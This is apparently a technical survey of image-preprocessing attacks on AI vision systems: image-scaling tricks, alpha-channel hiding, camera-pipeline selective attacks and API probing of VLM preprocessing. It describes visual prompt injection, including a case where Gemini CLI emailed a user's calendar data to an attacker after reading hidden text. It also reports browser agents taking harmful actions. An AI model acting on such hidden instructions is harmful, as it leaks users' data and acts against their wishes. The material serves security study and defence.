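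Quiring and colleagues hid pictures in 600 cover images, at downscaling ratios from 2 to 10, and gave the downscaled results to the classifier VGG19. The attack easily fooled the classifier with every library they tried, and its lowest success rate was 87%, with Pillow's bilinear method. People were harder to fool. Most of the 36 participants missed the hidden picture when the attack was built for OpenCV or TensorFlow and the ratio exceeded 5, but participants always noticed it when the attack was built for Pillow's bilinear or bicubic method, which use widened kernels.

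### What the attacker has to know

The same file works on many networks because the downscaled copy is an ordinary picture of a wolf, so "wolf" is the correct label. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the attack would succeed even against a network that resisted every adversarial perturbation. The attacker needs to know only the resizing algorithm and its output size, but must get both right.

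Changing the output size by one pixel can change what a downscaled image shows. Xiao and colleagues built a 1024 × 1024 image with four hidden animals. A different animal appears when OpenCV's bilinear method downscales the image to 201, 202, 203 or 204 pixels per side.

With nearest-neighbour sampling, the attack fails if the attacker expects the wrong output size. Suppose an attacker expects software to shrink an 896-pixel image to 224 pixels by keeping every fourth column, starting with the first. If the software shrinks it to 256 pixels instead, the first eight columns it keeps are 0, 3, 7, 10, 14, 17, 21 and 24. The attacker changed only two of these, columns 0 and 24, and the same proportion holds across the image. The same happens with the rows, so one pixel in sixteen of the smaller picture comes from the hidden wolf and the others from the sheep.

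An attack can fail if the attacker guesses the wrong library, even when both libraries use the same kernel and produce images of the same size. At a ratio of 4, OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method keeps the first of every four columns and Pillow's keeps the third. An attacker can therefore alter a picture of a sheep so that it becomes a wolf in one library and stays a sheep in the other. Because the two sets of columns don't overlap, the attacker could also hide a different picture for each library.

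If the attacker wrongly expects nearest-neighbour sampling and the software averages 4 × 4 blocks, the shrunken copy is the sheep plus a sixteenth of the difference between the two pictures, so a difference of 128 levels becomes 8. Quiring and colleagues found that traces like these no longer made the classifier give the attacker's chosen answer, but sometimes changed its answer to something else. A system whose answer changes in this way isn't fully spared by the definition of selectivity used here.

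Other steps before resizing can also interfere with the attack. Xiao and colleagues explain that cropping changes the dimensions the attacker used in the calculation, and that blurring mixes the chosen pixels with their neighbours. Blurring disrupts attacks on bilinear and bicubic resizing more than attacks on nearest-neighbour sampling, where a blurred version of the hidden picture may survive. An attacker who knows about a reversible step can compensate for it. The choice of pictures also matters, since hiding a black picture in a white one leaves visible dark dots.

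These requirements help an attacker who wants to mislead one system and spare another. An ordinary adversarial image may also fool the second system, but a hidden picture reaches the second network only if that system's resizing step selects the same pixels.

### Hiding a perturbation instead of a picture

If an image turns into a wolf when it is downscaled, anyone who looks at the smaller copy can see the wolf. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) instead hide an adversarial perturbation, so the smaller copy still looks like the full-size image but the network misclassifies it.

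In some attacks, the attacker sees only the system's final label. These attacks usually start from an image that the system already misclassifies and move it closer to the clean photograph. At each round the attacker adds random noise, checks which versions still fool the system, and uses the results to estimate a better direction. If the attacker draws the noise at the full size of the file, most of it is wasted. With nearest-neighbour sampling at a ratio of 4, fifteen sixteenths of the noise's energy falls on pixels that the resizing step ignores, and so lies in that step's null space.

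Gao and colleagues draw the noise at the network's input size and map it back to the file. An exact mapping would mean solving an image-scaling problem for every sample, so they use a single gradient of that problem. When resizing is a matrix R and the small noise image is u, the result is proportional to

$$R^{\top}u ,$$

which places each noise value on the source pixels that feed it, in proportion to their weights. The search then spends its perturbation where it has an effect. The method improved two existing attacks, and it still exploited the resizing step behind four of five defences built to stop image-scaling attacks. It also worked against a commercial image-analysis service.

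This version is no longer independent of the network, since the perturbation has to fool a particular classifier, but it may affect other systems less. A 16-level change to the one pixel that the target samples from each 4 × 4 block becomes a one-level change in a system that averages the block, and few networks would respond to that.

### Hidden instructions for vision-language models

VLMs read text in images, so an attacker can hide words instead of another picture. If the model treats those words as a request from the user, the attack is a prompt injection. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, reports successful attacks on Google's command-line tool Gemini CLI, Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI service Genspark.

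In the most serious case, a user gave Gemini CLI a harmless-looking image, and the model emailed data from the user's calendar to the attacker. Resizing the image revealed the instruction to do this, but the theft also depended on the tool that connected Gemini CLI to the user's other accounts, which by default approved every action without asking. Such attacks were also harder to notice because Gemini CLI showed no preview of the image and Vertex AI Studio showed the full-size version instead of the resized one the model received.

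Trail of Bits had to identify each product's resizing algorithm and library before attacking it, which fits the older results. The company released Anamorpher, an open-source tool that builds such images for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing. For bicubic resizing, the tool starts with a picture that has large dark areas and adjusts the pixels there that the resizing weights most heavily, so that dark text appears against a coloured background in the smaller copy. The post's demonstrations show that the products were vulnerable in August 2025, but it gives no success rates to show how reliably the attack worked.

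*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports success rates for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its program changes a large image, sends it to the model, scores the answer and uses the score to choose the next change. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for static images, which are not adjusted in response to the model's answers.

These numbers should be read with caution. The detailed results give success rates of 87% for one search method and 91% for the other, over 100 trials each on a set of 20 images, with no separate results for the static images. Each round of the search requires a call to the model, yet the paper reports an average of 23.4 rounds per success and only about 12.5 calls per trial. Zeeshan and Satti call the changes imperceptible, but the average distance for the first method corresponds to a typical change of about 22 brightness levels, and they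 didn't test the images on people. They also don't report checking that the full-size images leave the model's answer unchanged. Without that check, an image might mislead the model at any size, so the success rate is weak evidence about the effect of resizing.

### Images that survive good resizing

The attacks described so far exploit software that skips pixels. Two studies from 2026 present attacks that exploit the loss of fine detail, which is unavoidable even in good downscaling.

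In *CAA*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) make what they call camouflaged adversarial examples by adding two perturbations to a photograph. The first consists mainly of broad, smooth changes that mislead a network, and the second mainly of fine detail that counteracts them, so a network still gives the right answer on the altered photograph. Shrinking the photograph or compressing it as a JPEG removes much of the fine detail, and the first perturbation then misleads the network. To a person, the photograph looks unchanged both before and after this processing.

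An attacker can't know how much detail the target system will remove. Zou and colleagues therefore vary image size and JPEG quality at random while training a network to generate the misleading part, then optimise the camouflage separately for each photograph. In their tests on 448 × 448 images, the two parts together changed no pixel value by more than 16 levels.

Before any shrinking or compression, ordinary networks that the attacker had not used labelled 63.0% of the images correctly, so more than a third of the images already misled them. Networks trained to resist adversarial images labelled 84.3% correctly. After preprocessing, the images fooled these resistant networks up to 96.3% of the time. Camouflaging the attack before preprocessing was harder than making it work afterwards. Without the camouflage, almost the same share of images fooled the networks after preprocessing, but networks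 had labelled only 7.2% correctly beforehand.

The attack remained strong with bilinear, bicubic, nearest-neighbour and area-averaging downscaling, so the attacker no longer has to guess which kernel the system uses. However, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the images have no effect if the system neither shrinks nor compresses them. They would therefore tend to fool a system that shrinks the file carefully, but not one that keeps it at full size.

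*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle to text. An image generator draws a textured scene, such as dense foliage or woven fabric, in which the large light and dark areas form letters. The texture obscures the letters at full size, and shrinking the image removes the texture and reveals them.

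They tested 300 images, made from 30 texts and 10 kinds of scene, on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. An attack succeeded only if a model failed to report the text at 512 × 512 pixels and the same model reported it after the researchers had shrunk the image. This is a direct measure of selectivity between two sizes, with the network held constant. At 64 × 64 pixels the rates ranged from 54.33% for Gemini to 62.67% for Qwen, but they fell quickly at larger sizes:

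| Size after shrinking | Reduction from 512 pixels | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 times | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 times | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 times | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 times | 5.60% |

The models differed most at 128 pixels, where the rate was 30.7% for Claude and 7.0% for Gemini. In a separate test on a smaller Qwen model, changing the resizing method to area resampling reduced the success rate only from 68% to 67%.

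Zhao and colleagues also placed the images on web pages and asked agents, models that operate a browser, to carry out tasks there. The Gemini agent reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases and the GPT-4o agent in 30.33%. Both took harmful actions far less often. The Gemini agent did so in 12 of 300 cases (4.00%), compared with 7 (2.33%) in the baseline condition, and the GPT-4o agent in 11 (3.67%), compared with 5 (1.67%). Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

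### Pipelines that keep high resolution

No current VLM pipeline with published sizes reduces an ordinary image to 64 × 64 pixels. Zhao and colleagues call that size a stress test, and their results suggest that this attack poses little risk to a user who uploads a 512-pixel image to a current model.

The results don't rule out the attack at larger sizes. The researchers selected training examples by whether the text appeared at 64 pixels, so the lower rates at other sizes apply to images chosen for 64 pixels. Images made for 224 pixels might do better. The study also changed the output size and the degree of shrinking together. It didn't test reducing a 4096-pixel image to 512 pixels, which removes as much relative detail as reducing a 512-pixel image to 64 but leaves far more room for legible text.

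Current pipelines shrink images by widely different amounts. The table applies OpenAI's and Anthropic's published resizing rules to a square image of 4368 pixels per side, the example size in the *Chameleon* experiments. Neither company discloses its kernel, so the last two columns show the largest share of pixels that could affect the result if the software used a kernel of fixed width.

| Pipeline | Approximate side after shrinking | Ratio | Nearest neighbour | Fixed-width bilinear |
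|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 | 8.5 | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Older Claude models | 1,092 | 4.0 | 6.3% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high detail | 1,600 | 2.7 | 13% | 54% |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,932 | 2.3 | 20% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 4,368 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

At its default setting, GPT-6 Astra ignores no pixels, so an attacker has nowhere to hide content. The low-detail setting discards most of the image's information, regardless of the resampling kernel. The same attack could therefore fool the model at low detail but fail at the default setting.

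A large input size helps only if the image reaches the model without being shrunk. Trail of Bits notes that the software around a model may shrink images even when the model accepts many sizes. A chat application that shrinks an image before uploading it would make the attack possible again, and this resizing would not appear in the model vendor's documentation.

### The same idea at the decoding step

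A picture can also change before it is resized, in which case high resolution gives no protection. PNG and several other formats can store a fourth number for each pixel, called alpha, which sets how opaque the pixel is. An image viewer blends the picture with a background, usually white. Much AI software drops the alpha values and passes only the colours to the network. Xia and Chen's *AlphaDog*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, uses this difference to show one picture to people and another to the network.

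On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a viewer with a white background displays

$$E = \alpha I + (1-\alpha),$$

where I is the stored brightness and α the opacity. The attacker stores the hidden picture as I, chooses the picture E that people should see, and solves for the opacity:

$$\alpha = \frac{1-E}{1-I}.$$

If the hidden picture has a brightness of 0.1 at some pixel and the visible one 0.7, the opacity is one third. A person sees 0.7, but a network receives 0.1 if its software drops the opacity values. Opacity can't exceed 1, so the hidden picture has to be darker than the visible one at every pixel. The method also works only in the grey parts of an image, because one opacity value can't adjust three colour channels independently.

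Xia and Chen examined 80 open-source models and 20 commercial services, some of which have since been replaced. Ninety-eight dropped the alpha values, and an image built for one of them fooled all the others, whatever their networks or input sizes. The remaining two blended the picture with a black or a white background. On a white background, the network would receive the same 0.7 that a person sees, so the image would not fool the system. The value would be about 0.03 on a black background, which is close to neither picture. Xia and Chen had to build separate images to mislead these two systems.

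## Misleading one camera pipeline while sparing others

A camera runs its own preprocessing pipeline before it saves a photograph. Each point on the sensor measures only red, green or blue light, so the sensor's unprocessed readings (RAW data) hold one number per pixel. An image signal processor then adjusts the colours for the lighting, fills in the two missing colours at each pixel from neighbouring pixels (demosaicing), reduces noise and corrects the contrast. Processors differ in how they do this, so two of them can turn the same RAW data into different photographs.

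In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) used these differences to show, more clearly than any work so far, that preprocessing can make an attack selective. They ran the same classifier on the output of several image processors and altered images so that the classifier gave a wrong answer with one processor but kept its answer with the others.

### From a strict condition to a penalty

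Let F be the classifier, which assigns a probability to every label, and let t be the wrong label the attacker wants. The target system uses pipeline π_A and the spared system π_B. Ideally, the attacker would solve

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(F(\pi_A(x+\delta)),\,t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(\pi_B(x+\delta))=F(\pi_B(x)),$$

with one such condition for each spared system. The perturbation doesn't have to lie in the null space of π_B. It may reach the spared classifier as long as the output stays the same. But the condition is still very strict, because it fixes the probability of every label, and Phan and colleagues warn that the only perturbations that meet it may be ones that fail to mislead the target.

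They therefore replace the condition with a penalty:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(F(\pi_A(x+\delta)),\,t\big)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,\ell\big(F(\pi_{B_i}(x+\delta)),\,F(\pi_{B_i}(x))\big).$$

The first term is the usual attack loss. The second is smallest when each spared system gives the same probabilities for the adversarial image as for the clean one. The weights λ set how much sparing each system matters to the attacker, and Phan and colleagues set them all to 1.

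The loss ℓ is cross-entropy, which responds to a change in confidence well before the label changes. Suppose the spared system gives "sea urchin" a probability of 90% on the clean image and all other labels combined 10%. The penalty is 0.33 if the perturbation leaves these probabilities unchanged, 0.55 if "sea urchin" drops to 60%, and 2.08 if it drops to 10%. So the attacker has a reason to correct the perturbation while the spared system's answer is still right.

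The penalty had appeared earlier, in a 2019 attack on face recognition described in the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020). That attack added together a loss for an "enemy" system that should misread a face, a loss for a "friend" system that should recognise it, and a measure of distortion. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked a chosen set of models while keeping the images harmless to others. *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* (2020) reports attacks on one, two or three of four classifiers. These attacks all relied on differences between networks. Phan and colleagues applied the same idea to a single network behind different pipelines, and Hu and colleagues later used a related contrastive objective against commercial VLMs.

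In each round of the optimisation, the attacker can either add the terms and take a single step, or take one step to mislead the target and then another to restore the spared systems. Phan and colleagues report that alternating works better. A likely reason is that PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so in a combined step the larger term determines which way each pixel moves. With alternating steps of equal size, a pixel stays roughly in place where the two aims conflict, and the perturbation builds up only where they agree. The size of the benefit is unclear, because an earlier version of the paper describes only the combined step but reports the same success rates.

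### A stand-in for hardware that has no gradient

Both steps need a gradient, so the attacker has to calculate backwards through the image processor. That is impossible with a proprietary chip, because the attacker has access only to the RAW input and the finished picture.

An attacker could estimate the gradient by trying many small changes to the image. Phan and colleagues rejected this method because it takes a few thousand attempts per image, and their equipment took three seconds per capture. At 3,000 attempts each, one image would take two and a half hours, and 1,000 images would take more than three months.

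Instead they trained a neural network to imitate each processor, since a network can supply gradients. Their first version learned from 4,200 images and produced pictures that looked much like the real processor's, but attacks computed on it often failed on the hardware. The training images contained no adversarial patterns, so the network had little chance to learn how the chip changes them. The optimisation may also settle on a perturbation that works only because of errors in the network's output that are too faint to see.

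They solved this by refining each stand-in around the images they planned to attack:

1. They computed several adversarial perturbations for each image on the first stand-in, with random wrong labels and random strengths.
2. They ran the altered images through the real processor and recorded the results.
3. They continued training the stand-in on these new pairs.
4. They computed the final attack on the refined stand-in.

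In attacks without the penalty, refinement raised the success rate on the hardware by more than 12 percentage points at every perturbation limit tested. In one example, the real system still classified a snowbird picture as "snowbird" when it was altered using the first stand-in, but classified it as "Shetland", the attacker's choice, with 89% confidence when it was altered using the refined one. Selective attacks depended on refinement even more. Without it, their success rates were not high even at large limits, because these attacks need gradients that are accurate for every processor at once.

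### Four processors and one classifier

Phan and colleagues displayed 1,000 ImageNet photographs on a monitor and captured them with an industrial camera. They added each perturbation to the RAW data, then passed the same altered data to four processors. They limited the change in each value to 2,000 on a 16-bit scale, about 3% of the range and close to the usual limit of 8/255. The target of each attack was a randomly chosen wrong label.

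Two of the processors were hardware, Intel's Movidius Myriad 2 and ARM's Mali-C71, and both apply a long sequence of steps that reduce noise and adjust tone and colour. The other two were simple programs. One only balances the colours and demosaics, and the other does the same and then applies a bilateral filter, which smooths the picture by averaging nearby pixels of similar colour. Phan and colleagues shrank the results to 224 × 224 pixels for a ResNet-101, which they had already fine-tuned on processed images so that unfamiliar colours alone wouldn't make it do badly.

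The table compares attacks with and without the penalty. An attack succeeds on the target only if the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label, but any wrong label counts as a failure to spare another system.

| Target processor | Success on the target, without penalty | Success on the target, with penalty | Errors behind the other three, without penalty | Errors behind the other three, with penalty |
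|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 92.2% | 28.4–39.7% | 0.0–4.3% |
| Mali-C71 | 94.4% | 93.8% | 14.5–34.3% | 0.0–4.8% |
| Demosaicing and bilateral filter | 97.3% | 97.3% | 18.9–94.3% | 0.0–4.7% |
| Demosaicing only | 98.2% | 98.2% | 23.3–40.4% | 0.0–4.8% |

The penalty reduced the attack's success on the target by at most 1.3 points. It had a much larger effect on the other systems, especially between the two programs. Without the penalty, 94.3% of the images built for the bilateral filter also misled the classifier when the filter was absent, and the penalty reduced that share to zero.

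Every spared chip had an error rate between 4.2% and 4.8%, compared with 0.0% for every spared program. The programs are simple enough to differentiate exactly, but the attacker had to rely on imperfect approximations of the chips, which probably explains the difference.

A system can assign the same label with much less confidence, so Phan and colleagues also counted the images on which a spared system's confidence changed by more than 0.15. This happened on 30.3% to 97.3% of images without the penalty, depending on the pair of processors, and on at most 7.1% with it.

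Under their strictest measure, an image passes only if the target gives the chosen label and every other system keeps its original label, with its confidence changing by no more than 0.15. According to the paper's supplement, 87.6% of images passed for the Myriad 2, 88.9% for the Mali-C71, 91.4% for the bilateral filter and 92.1% for demosaicing alone. These are the best figures for selectivity as defined here, since separate averages can't show how often the same image fools the target and spares the others. The paper's conclusion gives "more than 90%" for this measure, which is true for the two programs but not for the two chips.

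### Why the spared classifier keeps its answer

The pictures from all four processors contain visible traces of the perturbation, often with a similar large-scale structure, so exact cancellation does not explain these results. Only the target processor's picture changes the classifier's answer. In one case, the classifier called a sea urchin a "cowboy hat" with 93% confidence when the Myriad 2 processed the image, but still called it a sea urchin with 85% to 92% confidence when the other three did.

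Each processor changes the perturbation differently. In another example, the Mali-C71 suppressed it in a dark corner where the other processors let it through. Phan and colleagues suggest that the classifier treats the versions from the spared pipelines as noise. This fits the penalty, which favors patterns that affect the classifier strongly in one form and weakly in the others.

The two programs differ only slightly, since one applies a bilateral filter to the picture that the simpler one produces. A perturbation that disappears during demosaicing therefore never reaches the filter. The attacker has to find a pattern that survives demosaicing and becomes misleading only after the filter smooths it.

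### Two lenses in front of the same processor

In a second experiment, Phan and colleagues kept the classifier and image processor fixed and compared a commercial Fujinon lens with a simple three-element plastic lens made for the study. This time they altered the picture on the monitor instead of the RAW data, so the perturbation had to pass through the air, the lens and the sensor. The stand-ins imitated that whole path. Because the path weakens fine patterns, they raised the limit on the perturbation to 20 of the 255 brightness levels.

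| Target lens | Success on the target, without and with penalty | Errors with the other lens, without and with penalty | Images that passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujinon | 96.7%, 90.7% | 41.4%, 4.5% | 82.6% |
| Plastic triplet | 95.9%, 91.5% | 34.3%, 5.2% | 83.9% |

Making the attack selective reduced its success on the target lens by up to six points, a larger drop than with the processors. The perturbations for the two lenses had different textures. A lens passes some levels of detail more strongly than others, and Phan and colleagues think the attack concentrates on the levels that the target lens passes well.

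In the same study, attacks through the plastic lens and the Mali-C71 succeeded 0.1% of the time when the attacker ignored the camera and optimised the displayed picture as if it reached the classifier unchanged. The success rate was up to 95% when the attacker modelled the camera. An accidental mismatch between the assumed and actual pipelines can therefore defeat an attack almost completely, even though mild cropping and resizing have little effect.

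The camera can also strengthen a perturbation. When Phan and colleagues attacked a network trained to resist adversarial images, they succeeded up to 58.2% of the time, compared with the 26.6% its developers had reported. They used the same limit of 16 levels for changes to the image on the monitor, but the camera's image processor enlarged the changes beyond that limit.

### Later work on cameras

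The selective attack seems to have no well-known replication. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) credits Phan and colleagues with pioneering it, and *ISPCloak* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) still cites only the paper by Phan and colleagues as an example of a camera-specific attack. But later studies support separate parts of the result.

Li and Chen (2022), in *Adversarial RAW*, trained a stand-in for OpenISP, an open-source image processor, and used it to build image-scaling attacks in RAW data. After OpenISP processed the data and other software shrank the result, a classifier recognised the hidden picture every time. This confirms that an attack built with a learned stand-in can work on the real processor. The task is easier, though, because the hidden picture only has to look right, and Li and Chen didn't test whether the attack would fail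 with another processor.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024, *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*) tested printed patches meant to hide the person carrying them from a detector. They photographed the same scenes with six cameras and ran the same detector on all the images. An existing patch, designed without considering the camera, hid the person in 35% of the Canon images and none of the iPhone images. These rates are rough because there were only 20 images per camera, but they show that an attack can spare a camera by accident.

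Wei and colleagues then used a simulated processor for the opposite purpose, to make one patch that misleads every camera. They alternated between adjusting the patch to hide the person and adjusting the processor's settings to reveal the person, so the patch had to work under many settings. The finished patch succeeded on 90% to 100% of images from every camera. An attacker can therefore mislead all of the cameras despite their differences, and whether an attack is selective or general depends largely on the objective the attacker chooses.

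*All You Need is RAW* (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021) describes a defence based on camera processing. It converts an incoming picture back into estimated RAW data and then processes it again, which disrupts perturbations computed for the original picture. Under a PGD attack with a limit of 4/255, a ResNet-101 with this defence classified 66.2% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 50.1% for the best competing method. The defence gave less protection against an attacker who had modelled the extra processing. Accuracy dropped to 38.9% under BPDA, an attack that approximates steps it can't differentiate, much as a learned stand-in does.

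### What the attacker needed

Phan and colleagues show that preprocessing alone can make an attack selective, but they gave the attacker advantages that are rare outside a laboratory. The attacker knew the classifier's weights and could run every processor as often as necessary, including those the attack was meant to spare. In the main experiment the attacker also edited RAW data, which someone who uploads an ordinary image file to an online service can't do. All four processors received the same capture, with identical noise, focus and framing, whereas two real cameras pointed at one scene would differ in all of these.

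The penalty also covers only the systems the attacker includes in it. Phan and colleagues did not test their images on a fifth processor. Without a penalty, the error rate with another processor ranged from 14.5% to 94.3%, so an attacker has little reason to assume that a system left out of the penalty will be spared.

The stand-ins were trained on pairs of images, one before processing and one after, and the refinement step needed new pairs for every attack. A user of a commercial assistant cannot collect these pairs, because the service returns only the model's answer and not the processed image.

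## Inferring the preprocessing of a model behind an API

An attacker who wants an image to mislead one system but not another has to know roughly how both preprocess it. A commercial assistant's API, the interface that programs use to send it requests, returns only text. An attacker can still infer a good deal about the preprocessing from that text, because preprocessing affects which questions a model gets wrong.

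### Guessing a classifier's preprocessing and checking the guess

In 2022 Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much not knowing a classifier's preprocessing hinders an attacker who sees only its final label. They defined perturbation size as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A standard attack on a ResNet classifier needed an average perturbation of 3.7 without preprocessing and 28.5 when one unknown step, such as resizing or compression, came first. Tuning the attack or running it longer did not close the gap.

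An attacker who knows the preprocessing step can sometimes fool the model with almost as small a perturbation as if there were no preprocessing. In one test, nearest-neighbour sampling shrank images from 1024 to 224 pixels per side. The attack needed a perturbation of 16.5 if it ignored the resizing and 3.7 if it took the resizing into account, compared with 3.6 when there was no resizing.

Sitawarin and colleagues recover the unknown step by guessing and checking:

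1. The attacker finds two almost identical images that the classifier labels differently. Starting from any two images with different labels, the attacker mixes their pixels and then averages them, checking the label each time, until the images differ by a single brightness level at a single pixel. This takes about 40 queries.
2. The attacker guesses a step, such as bilinear resizing to 224 × 224 pixels.
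3. On their own computer, the attacker makes many small random changes to both images, keeping only changes that the guessed step removes completely.
4. The attacker submits the changed images. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same numbers as before and again gives two different labels. If it is wrong, some of the changes get through. The two images lie so close to the boundary between the labels that these changes often push both to the same side, and the classifier then gives them the same label.

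The attacker keeps only changes that the guessed step would remove, either because they lie in its null space or because they disappear when it rounds its results. A wrong guess can therefore pass the test if the real step removes everything that the guessed one does. For example, an attacker who guesses a crop to 240 pixels changes only the pixels outside it, and a real crop to 224 pixels removes those too. The attacker can use this to find the crop size by binary search. Kernels that cancel the same patterns are harder to tell apart. Halving an image's size with a bicubic kernel has the same null space as halving it with a widened bilinear kernel, so the test could distinguish the two only through rounding.

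The number of queries depends mainly on how many possibilities the attacker has to consider:

| What the attacker has to find | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| Resizing to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |
| Resizing to one of seven common sizes, bilinear or bicubic | 49 |
| A central crop of any size | 52 |
| JPEG compression at any quality from 50 to 100 | 70 |

These figures come from tests on public Hugging Face classifiers, ten for each experiment. The classifiers' settings are published, so the researchers could check the results. For resizing, the method finds both the output size and the kernel.

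The 2019 image-scaling attack on four cloud services began with a similar search. Each probe image hid four animals, one for each of four scaling settings, so 150 probes were enough to cover all 600 combinations of 100 sizes, two libraries and three kernels.

The method of Sitawarin and colleagues is hard to apply to a VLM because it relies on a classifier that always gives the same label to the same image, so that a difference of one brightness level can matter. Hu and colleagues note that a commercial VLM may answer the same request differently each time, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. They therefore look for errors large enough to show up in averages.

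### Counting coloured squares

The probe is a picture of a 6 × 6 grid of squares, each in one of eight colours chosen at random. The model has to say how many squares the grid has on each side. People can answer at a glance, but some models fail at particular square sizes.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to the patches into which a vision transformer cuts its input. Suppose the patches are 16 pixels wide and the grid starts in the top-left corner. If each coloured square is 48 pixels wide, it holds exactly 3 × 3 patches, so each patch contains a single flat colour and the edges between the squares fall between patches. If the squares are 50 pixels wide, their edges cut through patches, and the model can detect the contrast inside them.

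If the probe uses too many colours, a model can find the answer by counting the different colours along one row. Using too few makes the task so hard that the model guesses at every size. With eight colours, the models were accurate enough for drops in accuracy to stand out.

In the first stage, the attacker varies D and records the model's accuracy at each value. If the pipeline leaves small images at their original size, accuracy drops whenever D is a multiple of the patch size P, so the distance between drops equals P. For Claude 3.7 the drops came at 28, 42, 56, 70 and 84 pixels, which implies a patch size of 14. For GPT-4.1-mini they came at 32, 48, 64 and 80, which implies 16.

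GPT-4o showed no regular drops, which a fixed-resolution pipeline would explain. The grid fills the whole file, so if the software resizes every file to 512 × 512 pixels, each coloured square ends up about 85.3 pixels wide whatever its original size, and varying D changes very little.

### Recovering GPT-4o's input size and patch size

The second stage makes the period visible again by adding blank space. The attacker places the grid in the top-left corner of a black canvas of L × L pixels and varies D while keeping the canvas the same size. If the software resizes the canvas to S × S, each coloured square arrives with a side of DS/L. Accuracy should drop when this is a multiple of P, so in the original file the drops are separated by

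$$T = \frac{PL}{S}.$$

On a canvas of 448 pixels, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped at 28, 42, 56 and 70 pixels, so the period T is 14 pixels. The formula then gives S/P = L/T = 448/14 = 32. If this ratio is right, the period should be 15, 16 and 17 pixels on canvases of 480, 512 and 544 pixels, and Hu and colleagues found exactly those periods. This is the strongest part of their evidence, because a chance pattern on one canvas would be unlikely to scale in proportion on three others.

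No number of canvases can determine S and P separately, because the period depends only on their ratio. An input of 448 pixels with 14-pixel patches would produce the same drops as one of 512 with 16-pixel patches. The third stage therefore tests the possible input sizes directly:

1. The attacker sends a set of grid images at an arbitrary size and records the answers.
2. The attacker resizes the same images to each candidate size and sends them again.
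3. For each pair of candidates, the attacker counts how often only one of them reproduces the original answer.

Resizing an image to the system's true input size before submitting it should change few answers, since the system would have done the same resizing. If the image is resized to a different size, the system resizes it again, which should change more answers.

Across 1,200 images, only the 512-pixel version reproduced the original answer in 320 cases, and only the 448-pixel version did so in 109. The other 771 were ties. If the two sizes were equally good, the wins should be about equal, and the usual measure of the imbalance is

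$$z = \frac{320-109}{\sqrt{320+109}} \approx 10.2.$$

Hu and colleagues required a value of about 3.1, which chance alone would exceed one time in a thousand. The 512-pixel size also clearly beat 480 and 544, while comparisons among the three losing sizes gave values of 1.1 or 1.2, well below the threshold. Since S = 512 and S/P = 32, the patch size P is 16.

They compared only these four sizes, so the test does not rule out another size with the same ratio, such as 1024 pixels with 32-pixel patches. However, *Using the Vision API*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, supports 512. It cites the company's documentation for the claim that the low-detail setting used in these tests shrinks an image to 512 pixels on its longest side.

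The probing also suggests that the software enlarges smaller images at this setting. If it had not enlarged the 448-pixel canvas, a 16-pixel patch would have produced drops every 16 pixels instead of every 14.

A full sweep covers about 40 square sizes with 1,200 images each, or 48,000 queries. Hu and colleagues used 1,200 images per size to get narrow error margins, but report that about 200 are enough to reveal the pattern. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 images and 1.4 with 1,200. The smaller sweep takes 8,000 queries and costs roughly 10 to 50 dollars. The investigation of GPT-4o took one sweep without padding and four with it, so a comparable one using five smaller sweeps would cost about 50 to 250 dollars, plus the cost of the consistency test.

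### Inferred and published values

Hu and colleagues tested their method on commercial models and on open models, whose settings anyone can check. The table compares their results with the open models' configurations and the vendors' documentation.

| Model | Inferred pipeline | Inferred patch size | Published settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 30B | Dynamic resolution | 16 | Patch size 16 |
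| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Dynamic resolution | 14 | Patch size 14 |
| InternVL 3.5 30B | Fixed, 448 × 448 | 14 | Patch size 14; 448-pixel tiles, with more tiles for larger images |
| Claude 3.7 and 4.5 | Dynamic resolution | 14 | 28-pixel squares; small images not resized |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Dynamic resolution | 16 | 32-pixel squares; small images not enlarged |
| GPT-4o | Fixed, 512 × 512 | 16 | 512 pixels at low detail, according to the forum post; patch size not published |

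The inferred patch sizes match the actual ones for all three open models, although the curve for Qwen2.5-VL was less clear, with lower overall accuracy and wide ranges of failure. InternVL is the most useful check on the GPT-4o result. Its input size is also 32 times its patch size, so the padded sweeps gave the same periods as GPT-4o's on the same canvases. The consistency test then correctly favoured 448 pixels.

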